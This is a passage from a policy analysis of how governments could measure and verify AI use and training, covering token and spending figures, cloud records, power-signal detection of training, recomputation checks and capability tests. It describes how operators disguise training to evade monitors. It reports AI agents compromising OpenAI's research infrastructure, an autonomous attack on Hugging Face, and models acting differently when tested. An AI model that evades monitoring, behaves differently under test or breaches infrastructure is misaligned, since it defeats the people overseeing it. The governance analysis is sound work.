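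Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the aim of keeping advanced AI in few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that this concentrates power and creates single points of failure, and that enforcing it would require ever harsher measures as AI becomes cheaper to build. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving cyberdefence and biosecurity, so that it can cope when many people have powerful AI.

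The disagreement depends largely on how much damage a model could do before defences caught up. Barnett's case assumes that some future models could cause an irreversible catastrophe. If that is right, resilience might fail the first time it was tested. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will advance and spread abruptly enough for this to happen, in which case the treaty would impose large burdens to prevent something unlikely.

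Barnett recommends some preparations short of a ban and says they would cost relatively little now. Governments would track existing chips, require location checks on new ones and fund research on monitoring. They would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that these buyers would rent computing power from large data centres instead. That would make the chips easier to count, but it would also leave more of them with a few companies, a concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

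## Tokens, spending and prices as measures of use

Hardware figures don't show how much people and companies use AI, but other evidence is more direct. AI companies count the tokens their models process and record what they spend on computing. Chip rental prices show whether computing power is scarce, and researchers can ask people how often they use AI or study samples of the messages they send it.

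Five tests help to compare these signals:

- how much AI activity the signal covers
- whether its unit always stands for the same amount of work
- how soon the figure is available
- who holds the data
- how easily somebody could distort it.

Chip sales, for comparison, cover almost all AI activity and are hard to fake, but the amount of work each chip does keeps changing.

### Token totals

Token counts come closest to measuring AI output directly. Companies and analysts publish them for different periods, so the last column converts them to tokens per second:

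| Whose tokens | Published figure | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| All providers (estimate by Exponential View) | 40 quadrillion a quarter | 5.1 billion |
| Google, all platforms | 1.2 billion a second | 1.2 billion |
| Google, API only | Nearly 32 billion a minute | 530 million |
| Meta's employees | 60 trillion in a month | 23 million |

Epoch AI cited three of these figures in May 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports the API figure, which is from October. An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software use Google's models.

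Google's total was about a quarter of the estimate for all providers. Much of it probably comes from the AI summaries in Google's search results. Google could therefore raise its total by adding summaries to more searches, even if nobody asked for them.

Meta's figure shows how concentrated AI use can be. Its 85,000 employees are about one in 100,000 of the world's people, but the tokens they used equalled nearly 0.5% of the estimate for all providers. Epoch AI calculates that each employee used about a million output tokens a day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. Nobody could read that much text in a day, so agents working through tasks probably produced most of it.

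The measured growth rate also depends on which total an analyst follows. Google's token total for all platforms grew about tenfold in the year to spring 2026. Its API traffic rose 40% in three months, which would be 3.8-fold growth over a year if it continued. Growth may have slowed by the autumn, or API traffic may grow more slowly than token use in Google's own products. Counting users would give a much lower rate than either, as Google's Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year to pass a billion, an increase of about half.

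### Why a token is not a fixed amount of work

Published totals often combine input and output tokens, although a chip usually takes longer to generate an output token than to process an input token. If Google's services process eight input tokens for every output token, about 130 million of the 1.2 billion tokens a second are output. At 25 to 1 the figure is 46 million, and at 128 to 1 it is only 9 million.

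The amount of arithmetic per token also depends on the size of the model. A provider that moves simple questions from Kimi K2.6 to a model that uses a quarter as many parameters per token can process about four times as many tokens from those questions with the same amount of arithmetic.

Agents complicate the count further because they send the same text repeatedly, and most of it is already cached. If 95% of an agent's input is cached, an input total that includes cached tokens is 20 times as high as one that excludes them, so an outsider needs to know which total a provider publishes.

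People can also inflate token counts on purpose. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* mentions "tokenmaxxing", the habit of using as many tokens as possible, as one of the trends behind companies' rising AI costs. If managers treat token use as a sign of productivity, their staff have a reason to give agents pointless tasks. Those tasks still use computing power, so token counts remain evidence of how much computing takes place, but they overstate how much useful work AI does. Internal totals like Meta's are especially easy to inflate because employees do not pay for the tokens themselves.

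### What developers spend on computing

A developer's computing bill covers training, research and inference together, including work that never reaches a customer. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in Anthropic's spending at about 4-fold a year, and in OpenAI's at 3-fold. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports even faster recent growth for Anthropic, with a rise of 382% to nearly five times the level of the same quarter of 2025.

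OpenAI's spending has also risen steeply. For 2024, Epoch AI relies on media reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing, a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. In 2025 the company spent about $16 billion, and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, so Anthropic's bill was not far below that by the autumn.

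Anthropic published its third-quarter accounts on 2 November, 33 days after the quarter ended, as part of its plan to list on the stock market. The figures are unaudited, but false statements in such a filing can have serious legal consequences, so the figures are probably harder to distort than those in a press release or a leak.

The main difficulty is that a dollar does not always buy the same amount of compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Short-term compute made up about half of the third-quarter bill. If it costs twice as much, and Anthropic used none of it in the second quarter, when the bill was $5.6 billion, then spending would have risen by more than three-quarters but the amount of compute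 bought by only about a third.

Customers' spending is no easier to convert into use. Some Apple engineers reportedly have an AI allowance of $300 a day, which Epoch AI calculates buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* estimates that running 100 coding agents for 30 days costs between $300,000 and $1.3 million, depending on how fast they work.

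A total bill does not show what the compute was used for, either. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference. It derives the inference figure from Anthropic's revenue, reportedly $4.5 billion, and gross margin, reportedly 40%, by treating the other 60% of revenue as the cost of inference.

Only a small share of research and training compute goes into the final runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimates this share at about 12% for the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo models, and OpenAI's share is similar. A regulator who adds up the training compute of released models will therefore miss most of the compute used to develop them.

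### Why revenue is a weaker signal

Revenue covers only the AI use that customers pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, so it should follow paid use fairly closely while prices are steady.

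But prices have been falling. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $17.0 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. At the old prices, the same use would have raised revenue by about 52%.

Revenue is also a poor guide to compute. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier, but its spending on compute was only about five times as high. Revenue per dollar spent on compute then fell between the second and third quarters. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, calculates that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. In the third quarter it earned about $1.70.

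Different accounting rules make companies' revenues harder to compare. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as its own revenue. Epoch AI notes that before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of cloud companies' sales of its models.

Revenue may understate Chinese AI use even more. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but Kimi K2.6 costs less than a seventh as much per output token as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that price ratio applied to all eight companies and all their revenue came from tokens, the Chinese companies would sell about three-quarters as many output tokens as the two American ones. The true figure could be very different, because Chinese companies also earn money from advertising, licences and government contracts.

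### AI use inside the developers

The companies that make AI are among its heaviest users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher's daily use of coding agents there would have cost a customer more than $600, and use at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for nearly 25 hours, roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the value of this use has recently doubled about every month.

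Sales figures leave all of this out because OpenAI does not sell these tokens. The company's computing bill includes their cost, but that cost cannot be worked out from the total alone.

Internal use matters for oversight partly because developers can run new models before releasing them. Agents used internally also help with AI research. If they find better training methods, the compute needed for a given capability will fall faster, and a fixed legal threshold will go out of date sooner. Internal agents can also cause harm directly. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. No one could have anticipated the compromise from sales or public usage figures.

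Even a developer's total compute can stay nearly flat while its use changes greatly. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted work on it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, compute allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Researchers used most of the freed chips for other models, so the total fell by only about 2%.

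OpenAI's dollar figures are hard to interpret because they can rise when staff switch to a more expensive model, even if token use does not increase. The median was around $150 to $165 a day into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the jump came when researchers gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that its own staff rely on its products. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that all the figures in an earlier paper, including 98% adoption among employees, came from OpenAI, which sells the agent.

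### What chip rental prices reveal

Companies can rent AI chips by the hour, and rents rise when computing power is scarce and fall when chips stand idle. In the first months of 2026, rents rose by about 30%. They would normally fall, because newer chips do the same work for less money. If computing performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, the rent on an existing chip has to fall by about a third each year to stay competitive. An increase of 30% is therefore strong evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI thinks rapid growth at OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was scheduling its training around peak hours to reduce costs.

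Computing power still seems to have been scarce in the autumn. Short-term contracts often cost more because they are flexible, so the higher price Anthropic paid for them is weak evidence of scarcity by itself. But the company would hardly have spent $5 billion on short-term compute in one quarter if it could have got enough under cheaper contracts. Between May and October it also agreed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Anthropic's costs are evidence against a surplus, at least up to September, whereas falling rents would have supported investors' fears of overbuilding that autumn.

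Chip rental prices are available quickly, and an hour on a particular chip is a fairly stable unit. However, rental prices reflect only the balance between supply and demand. If both triple, the price may not change. Prices can also rise either because people use more AI or because chip deliveries are late.

The open rental market also covers only part of the world's AI computing power. A few large companies own most of that power and use much of it themselves. Large customers such as Anthropic sign private multi-year contracts, at prices that may differ greatly from advertised rates. A single large buyer can also push up the price for everyone else.

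### Usage samples and polls

Surveys can reach users whom no company reports on. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026. Epoch AI has also found that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, according to Stewart's summary of its research.

Polls count people, so someone who asks a chatbot one question a day counts as much as an engineer who runs 100 agents. People may also encounter AI without realising it. In one Epoch AI study, US adults recognised AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time, which is close to chance, so they could not reliably tell a pollster how many such images they see.

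Epoch AI's ChatGPT Usage explorer gives a closer view of what people do with AI. It draws on metadata (such as when each message was sent) from 8.3 million messages. A service that receives a billion messages a day would get that many in 12 minutes, but the sample is large enough to show broad patterns if the people in it are typical users. The explorer's main limits are that it covers only one company's chatbot and that some messages take far more computing than others.

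Scientific papers offer another way to sample AI use. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged using language models. These counts can include any model, even one that runs on a university's own computers, but they depend on what authors choose to disclose. Some of the increase may only be because more authors now disclose their use.

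The largest gap in this evidence is the private use of open-weight models. When a company runs a downloaded model on its own chips, the developer receives no payment and cannot count the tokens. A poll might reach employees who chat with the model, but it would miss software that uses the model automatically. Such use can be substantial. IBM Research and Red Hat, for example, served thousands of coding agents at once with an open-weight model. Private use is also an obvious choice for anyone who wants to avoid attention. Chip sales and electricity use still include this activity but do not show it separately.

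| Signal | Coverage | Stability of the unit | Delay | Who holds the data | Ease of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token totals | One provider, or a rough estimate for all | Low: depends on model, input and caching | Irregular | AI providers | High |
| Compute spending | All of a developer's training, research and inference | Medium: compute prices vary | About a month after the quarter, if the company files accounts | Developers and cloud companies | Low in filed accounts, higher in leaks |
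| Revenue | Paid use only | Low: depends on prices and accounting | About a month after the quarter, if the company files accounts | Developers | Low in filed accounts |
| Internal agent use | One developer's staff | Low: dollar values change with the model | Irregular | The developer | High |
| Chip rental prices | The open rental market | High for a given chip | Days | Rental companies | Medium |
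| Polls and usage samples | Selected people, services or papers | Low: people and messages differ in the work they create | Weeks or months | Pollsters, researchers and AI companies | Medium |

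## Records and checks inside data centres

Cloud companies record who rented which chips and for how long, because they need this information to bill customers. These records provide more regular evidence of AI activity than published token counts or leaked spending figures. Inspectors could also measure what the chips in a data centre are doing, or repeat some of the work to check that the operator has described it truthfully.

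### What cloud companies record

Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. The companies would keep records, check what their largest customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. From privacy policies and interviews with cloud companies, Heim and colleagues concluded that much of the necessary information already existed:

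| Record | What it helps to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Who the customer is | Customers can falsify much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Covers one cloud company only |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Type of work, amount of computing | Customers can alter the pattern, probably at a cost in speed |
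| How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Type of work, amount of computing | Only some companies collect it |
| Code and data | Exactly what the customer is running | Cloud companies normally cannot inspect it |

Billing records alone can sometimes rule out a large training run. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 30 days. Even at full 8-bit speed, those chips could perform only 2.6 × 10^25 operations, so the cloud company can rule out a training run of 10^26 operations on them without knowing their utilisation. However, the calculation leaves out chips the customer rents elsewhere and the compute used to train any existing model the customer started from.

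A customer who rents 50,000 chips could be training a model or serving millions of users. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to keep the chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between servers and little to the outside internet.

### Reporting and customer identification

US policy was moving towards such a system when Heim and colleagues wrote. The 2023 executive order required cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they also had to report clusters that had fast enough internal links and exceeded 10^20 operations per second, about the peak 8-bit speed of 50,000 H100s. The Department of Commerce proposed detailed identification rules in early 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later.

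Export controls have since renewed interest in cloud records. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would allow, but not require, cloud companies to tell the Department of Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

The department went further in November. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, describes an interim rule that limits remote access from certain countries to advanced AI chips and servers. Some cloud operations now need a licence, according to Radar Digital's *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers* (2026). *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the rule closes a loophole that let Chinese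 companies use restricted chips remotely.

To follow such a rule, a cloud company has to identify its customers well enough to know where they are and, ideally, who controls them. But the rule is meant to restrict access from certain countries, and it does not replace the old order's reports on large training runs.

The EU AI Act's compute threshold applies to model developers. A separate directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT capacity to report their energy use, data traffic and other figures, starting with data for 2023. About 340 H100s and their supporting equipment would need that much capacity, so the reports cover quite small sites. However, the reports describe whole data centres, and their energy and traffic totals do not identify customers or show whether anyone is training a model.

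### Telling training from inference

Unlike inference, training repeatedly updates the model's weights. Each update mostly moves data to and from memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. When thousands of chips train one model together, they also alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls regularly.

Researchers have looked for these patterns at several points between the chip and the power grid. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors inside Nvidia's chips, which report measurements such as power, temperature and memory use. A cloud company can rely on these readings to monitor customers, who do not control the underlying system. An inspector monitoring the cloud company can rely on them only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering.

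Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to record the current during permitted work, then flagged anything that did not match, without giving the detector examples of training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of an entire data centre.

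| Measurement | Evidence | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in the chip (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% in the hardest cases |
| Probe on the power cables (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 930 normal and 680 disguised recordings, one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% in the hardest case, at least 98% with an extra test |
| Probe and recordings of permitted work (Kimpson) | 23.4 hours, one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second periods flagged | At least 99.9% |
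| Meter for the whole site (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated data only | At least 96% of runs detected | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

Operators can try to defeat such checks by disguising their work or interfering with the evidence. This can make detection less likely, but it often makes training slower or more expensive.

False alarms may be a bigger practical problem than the accuracy figures suggest. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work. At that rate, a cloud company that ran 1,000 permitted jobs and 10 prohibited training runs would get about 30 false alarms and 10 correct ones. The simulated site meter has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each five-minute period, or about three a day. These methods are therefore better for choosing what to investigate than for proving that someone broke a rule.

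Kimpson's method raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In continuous monitoring, it found all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. But it needs a complete recording of permitted work. With one incomplete recording, the alarm was on almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. With another, the detector raised no alarms, so it missed all 188 periods. Inspectors can catch the second failure by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off.

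None of these experiments took place on a large working cluster. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once. Rahman and Tajdari's list of training types also omits reinforcement learning, which may be harder to classify because much of it consists of generating attempts at a task, and generating text is inference.

### Recomputing a sample

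A verifier can check an operator's records by repeating some of the work. The operator records the model, software, inputs and outputs of each job. The verifier then picks records at random, runs the same computations on trusted hardware and compares the results. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record.

Results do not always match exactly, even when the operator is honest, because computers round numbers after each calculation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same model answered the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs.

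Their own method allows for these small differences. To choose the next token, a model gives each candidate a score, and the software adds random noise and picks the candidate with the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed, the number that determines the noise, it can add exactly the same noise. It then calculates, from its own totals:

**deviation = highest total − total for the token the operator reported**

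The deviation is zero when both sides choose the same token, which happened for more than 98% of tokens. Rounding occasionally causes small deviations, while a different model causes more or larger ones. Within 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version with its weights reduced to 4-bit numbers. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different chips.

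Checking an answer takes less computing than producing it, because the verifier can process the finished answer all at once instead of generating it token by token. This is often three to five times as fast, so rechecking 1% of the output would take about 0.2–0.3% as much computing as producing all of it.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that exact matches are possible if the operator also records the hardware, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Most of these details rarely change, and the batch size adds just one number for each pass through the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the verifier does not need the same chips. The operator would have to avoid a few software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

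Verifying training this way is less developed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests rerunning random segments of a training run to check whether the results are approximately the same. The operator would have to save copies of the weights during the run and record which data was used after each one.

Recomputation can show that declared work is genuine, but not that the operator declared everything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes accounting for every chip-hour, so that too few are left unaccounted for to carry out a prohibited run. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified work accounts for 95% of them, the other 360,000 could still supply about 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is far below California's threshold, but it would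 matter under a much lower treaty limit.

Network records could help find undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest logging a random sample of the traffic inside a cluster and comparing it with what the declared jobs should produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture traffic for later checks, but the gateway is only a schematic design so far.

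### Records and location checks on the chip

A chip could also keep its own records. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. However, Nvidia designed these counters to find faults, and an operator with access to the chip's firmware might be able to change them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate processor, not yet built, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would issue verifiable receipts showing what data the chip had processed and how, and other processors could combine these receipts into a statement about a whole training run.

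Location checks are closer to being ready for use. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slower reply does not prove that the chip is further away, since the network may be slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

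The result would help officials detect smuggled chips, but it would not show who was using a chip or for what purpose. The November rule on cloud access therefore depends on customer records.

### How ready the methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Its author, Samar Ansari, later applied the same scale to 20 methods for governing inference (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). Some of the ratings are:

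| Readiness | Hardware | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Billing records, basic power monitoring, physical inspections | Token records, account identification, usage limits |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks, software location checks, chip registries | Proof that a model ran in a protected part of the hardware |
| Needs research and development | Secure operation counters, proof of training, guarantee processors | Zero-knowledge proofs, a hardware certificate for each output |
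| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties | Power monitoring for each request |

The hardware methods that a treaty would need most are among the least developed. Ansari rates 15 of the 20 methods for inference as usable now, but only in the sense that a major company already sells or uses the underlying technology. A method with this rating can still have gaps. For example, AI providers can link requests to an account, but they may not know who really controls it.

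Ansari also considers who each method would work against, and finds 13 of the 20 inference methods adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but none adequate against a state that runs models on its own hardware. Most of the methods depend on a cooperative provider, which such a state would not need. The readiness ratings involve a good deal of judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the methods and agreed with Ansari on five.

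In principle, zero-knowledge proofs would let an operator prove that it had run a particular model without revealing the model or its input, but they are too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that preparing and proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 41 days.

### Why capable inference gets harder to detect

Some checks identify advanced AI by how much compute it uses. Ansari argues that these checks will weaken in the same way as training thresholds, because the compute needed to run a model of a given capability falls as methods improve.

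Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capable agent service needs 60 chips today and that inspectors monitor clusters of more than 16. If the number of chips needed falls by two-thirds each year, the service will need 20 after one year and about 7 after two, which is too few for inspectors to monitor. Ansari therefore thinks such checks are usable at present levels of capability, but not permanently.

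The argument is sound for a fixed capability, although Ansari does not measure how quickly the compute needed for inference falls. It applies less clearly to the most capable systems, which often use more compute for each answer. Those systems might remain easy to detect even as older systems that were once the most capable became harder to detect. Checks that do not rely on the amount of compute, such as identifying customers, would not weaken as inference needs less of it.

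### Privacy, secrets and security

More detailed checks reveal more about the people and companies they cover. Total chip-hours and power use reveal relatively little, but records of individual requests can expose what users asked. Heim and colleagues point out that European privacy law protects individuals more strictly than companies, so monitoring a few large training runs raises fewer legal problems than monitoring everyone who uses a model.

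Probes meant to identify training could also expose companies' secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals to recover details of a model's design and even its weights. Cloud customers have a further reason to worry, because some cloud companies, such as Google, develop competing models.

Recomputation is especially sensitive, since the verifier may need the weights and the users' data. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak information, but call this "a tall order". Each extra copy of the weights could also be stolen.

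### Private clusters, small sites and distributed training

Cloud records do not cover companies that use their own chips, unless the law treats those companies as their own cloud providers. Heim and colleagues recommend treating them this way, so that a developer cannot escape the rules by owning its data centres. But the company would then be reporting on itself, so officials would need inspections or independent measurements to check its reports.

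Small sites are even harder to check. Private use of open-weight models may leave no cloud records, and token counts miss it too. Ansari concludes that only controls on the chips themselves could cover it.

Training spread over many sites weakens several checks. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every step, which requires very fast links. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer. The groups that trained the model INTELLECT-1 exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

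If a training run were split across several cloud companies, each company would have records of only its own part, and each part might be too small to report. The companies could combine their records, but they would have to share information about their customers. They would also have to reliably recognise training on their own chips, since any part that a company misclassified would be missing from the total.

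It is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the largest runs in single data centres. A model with 10 billion parameters is a hundredth the size of Kimi K2.6. The paper still warns that, if these methods keep improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect leading training runs by their physical size. It also cites Mueller, a more sceptical researcher, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all such infrastructure.

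## Capability tests and company disclosures

Testing a model is a more direct way for regulators to learn what it can do, since even a complete record of what a data centre's chips had computed would not show the resulting model's capabilities. Regulators can also require developers to disclose their safety plans and accidents. In late 2026, two leading developers brought outside researchers into their companies.

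### One scale for many benchmarks

Researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark can rank models only within a limited range, because weak models fail nearly every task and strong ones solve nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from educational testing. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, choosing the values that best fit the recorded scores:

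**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The scale can include two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both sets of tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

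In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had risen about 20 points from 154 a year earlier, compared with about 12 points in the eleven months before that.

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two before, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, and growth in that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes, which would not have shown up in chip sales, came at roughly the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

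### What a capability trigger would need

A capability trigger is a rule that applies when a model shows a given ability in tests, however much compute it used. Such a rule could have treated DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 3 alike in 2025, since they scored 139.3 and 138.7 on the index. A compute threshold separates them, because R1 used too little compute to reach even the EU's threshold, while Grok 3 was one of the most compute-heavy models of its time.

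However, a general index would be a poor trigger for oversight of a specific danger. A model could be unremarkable at most tasks and very good at finding flaws in software. Lawmakers would have to name the ability, choose tests for it and set a threshold score. They would also have to specify how hard testers must try, because a model that fails on a single attempt may succeed with better instructions, software tools or more compute for each answer.

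When scores are uncertain, it can be hard to tell whether a model is above a legal threshold. Suppose a law had set the threshold at 150 on the index in December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152, but the interval ran from 149 to 157, so OpenAI could have argued that its model was below the threshold. Epoch AI's newer scoring method gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. A law could similarly apply to any model with, say, at least a 20% chance of being above the threshold. It would then cover more of the dangerous models, but also more harmless ones.

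Some developers' safety policies already include capability triggers, but the wording can leave it unclear whether a model has met them. Anthropic, for example, has an early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The reviewers had seen extensive private data, so better access alone would probably not have settled whether the models had crossed it. A legal trigger would need a more precise definition, or an official with the power to decide whether it has been met.

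### The limits of testing

Capability tests require at least a partly trained model. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is too late. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it. The paper also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model.

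A failed test does not prove that an ability is absent. Some models behave differently when their input looks like a test, and the testers may have used the wrong method. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch AI's researchers had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, study security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome, but they think they might succeed with better prompting or a stronger model.

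Tests also become less informative as models improve. For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and s is 0.1 (both invented figures), a model at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, one at 170 should score 88% and one at 180 should score 95%. The first ten points of extra capability add 23 percentage points to the score, but the last ten add only 7, a difference small enough that a few faulty questions could hide it.

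Faulty benchmarks are common. Epoch AI reviewed eight in October 2026, verifying one and finding three flawed, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The other four came with too little information to judge. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

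A capability trigger needs as much maintenance as a compute threshold, but for a different reason. Better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute than a fixed threshold. A fixed pass mark stays meaningful as long as the test still measures the ability, but officials would have to replace tests that no longer do and find the equivalent pass mark on the new ones.

### How long a capability stays with a few developers

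While only a few companies have a model with a particular dangerous ability, a regulator can control access to that ability by regulating those companies. It can require them to block certain requests, for example, or to identify their customers. This stops working once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because users can download it, remove its safeguards and run it on their own chips. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore an estimate of how long such control lasts.

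Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly further than in October 2025. Emberson and Edwards, researchers at Epoch AI, put the average gap at 8 points. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

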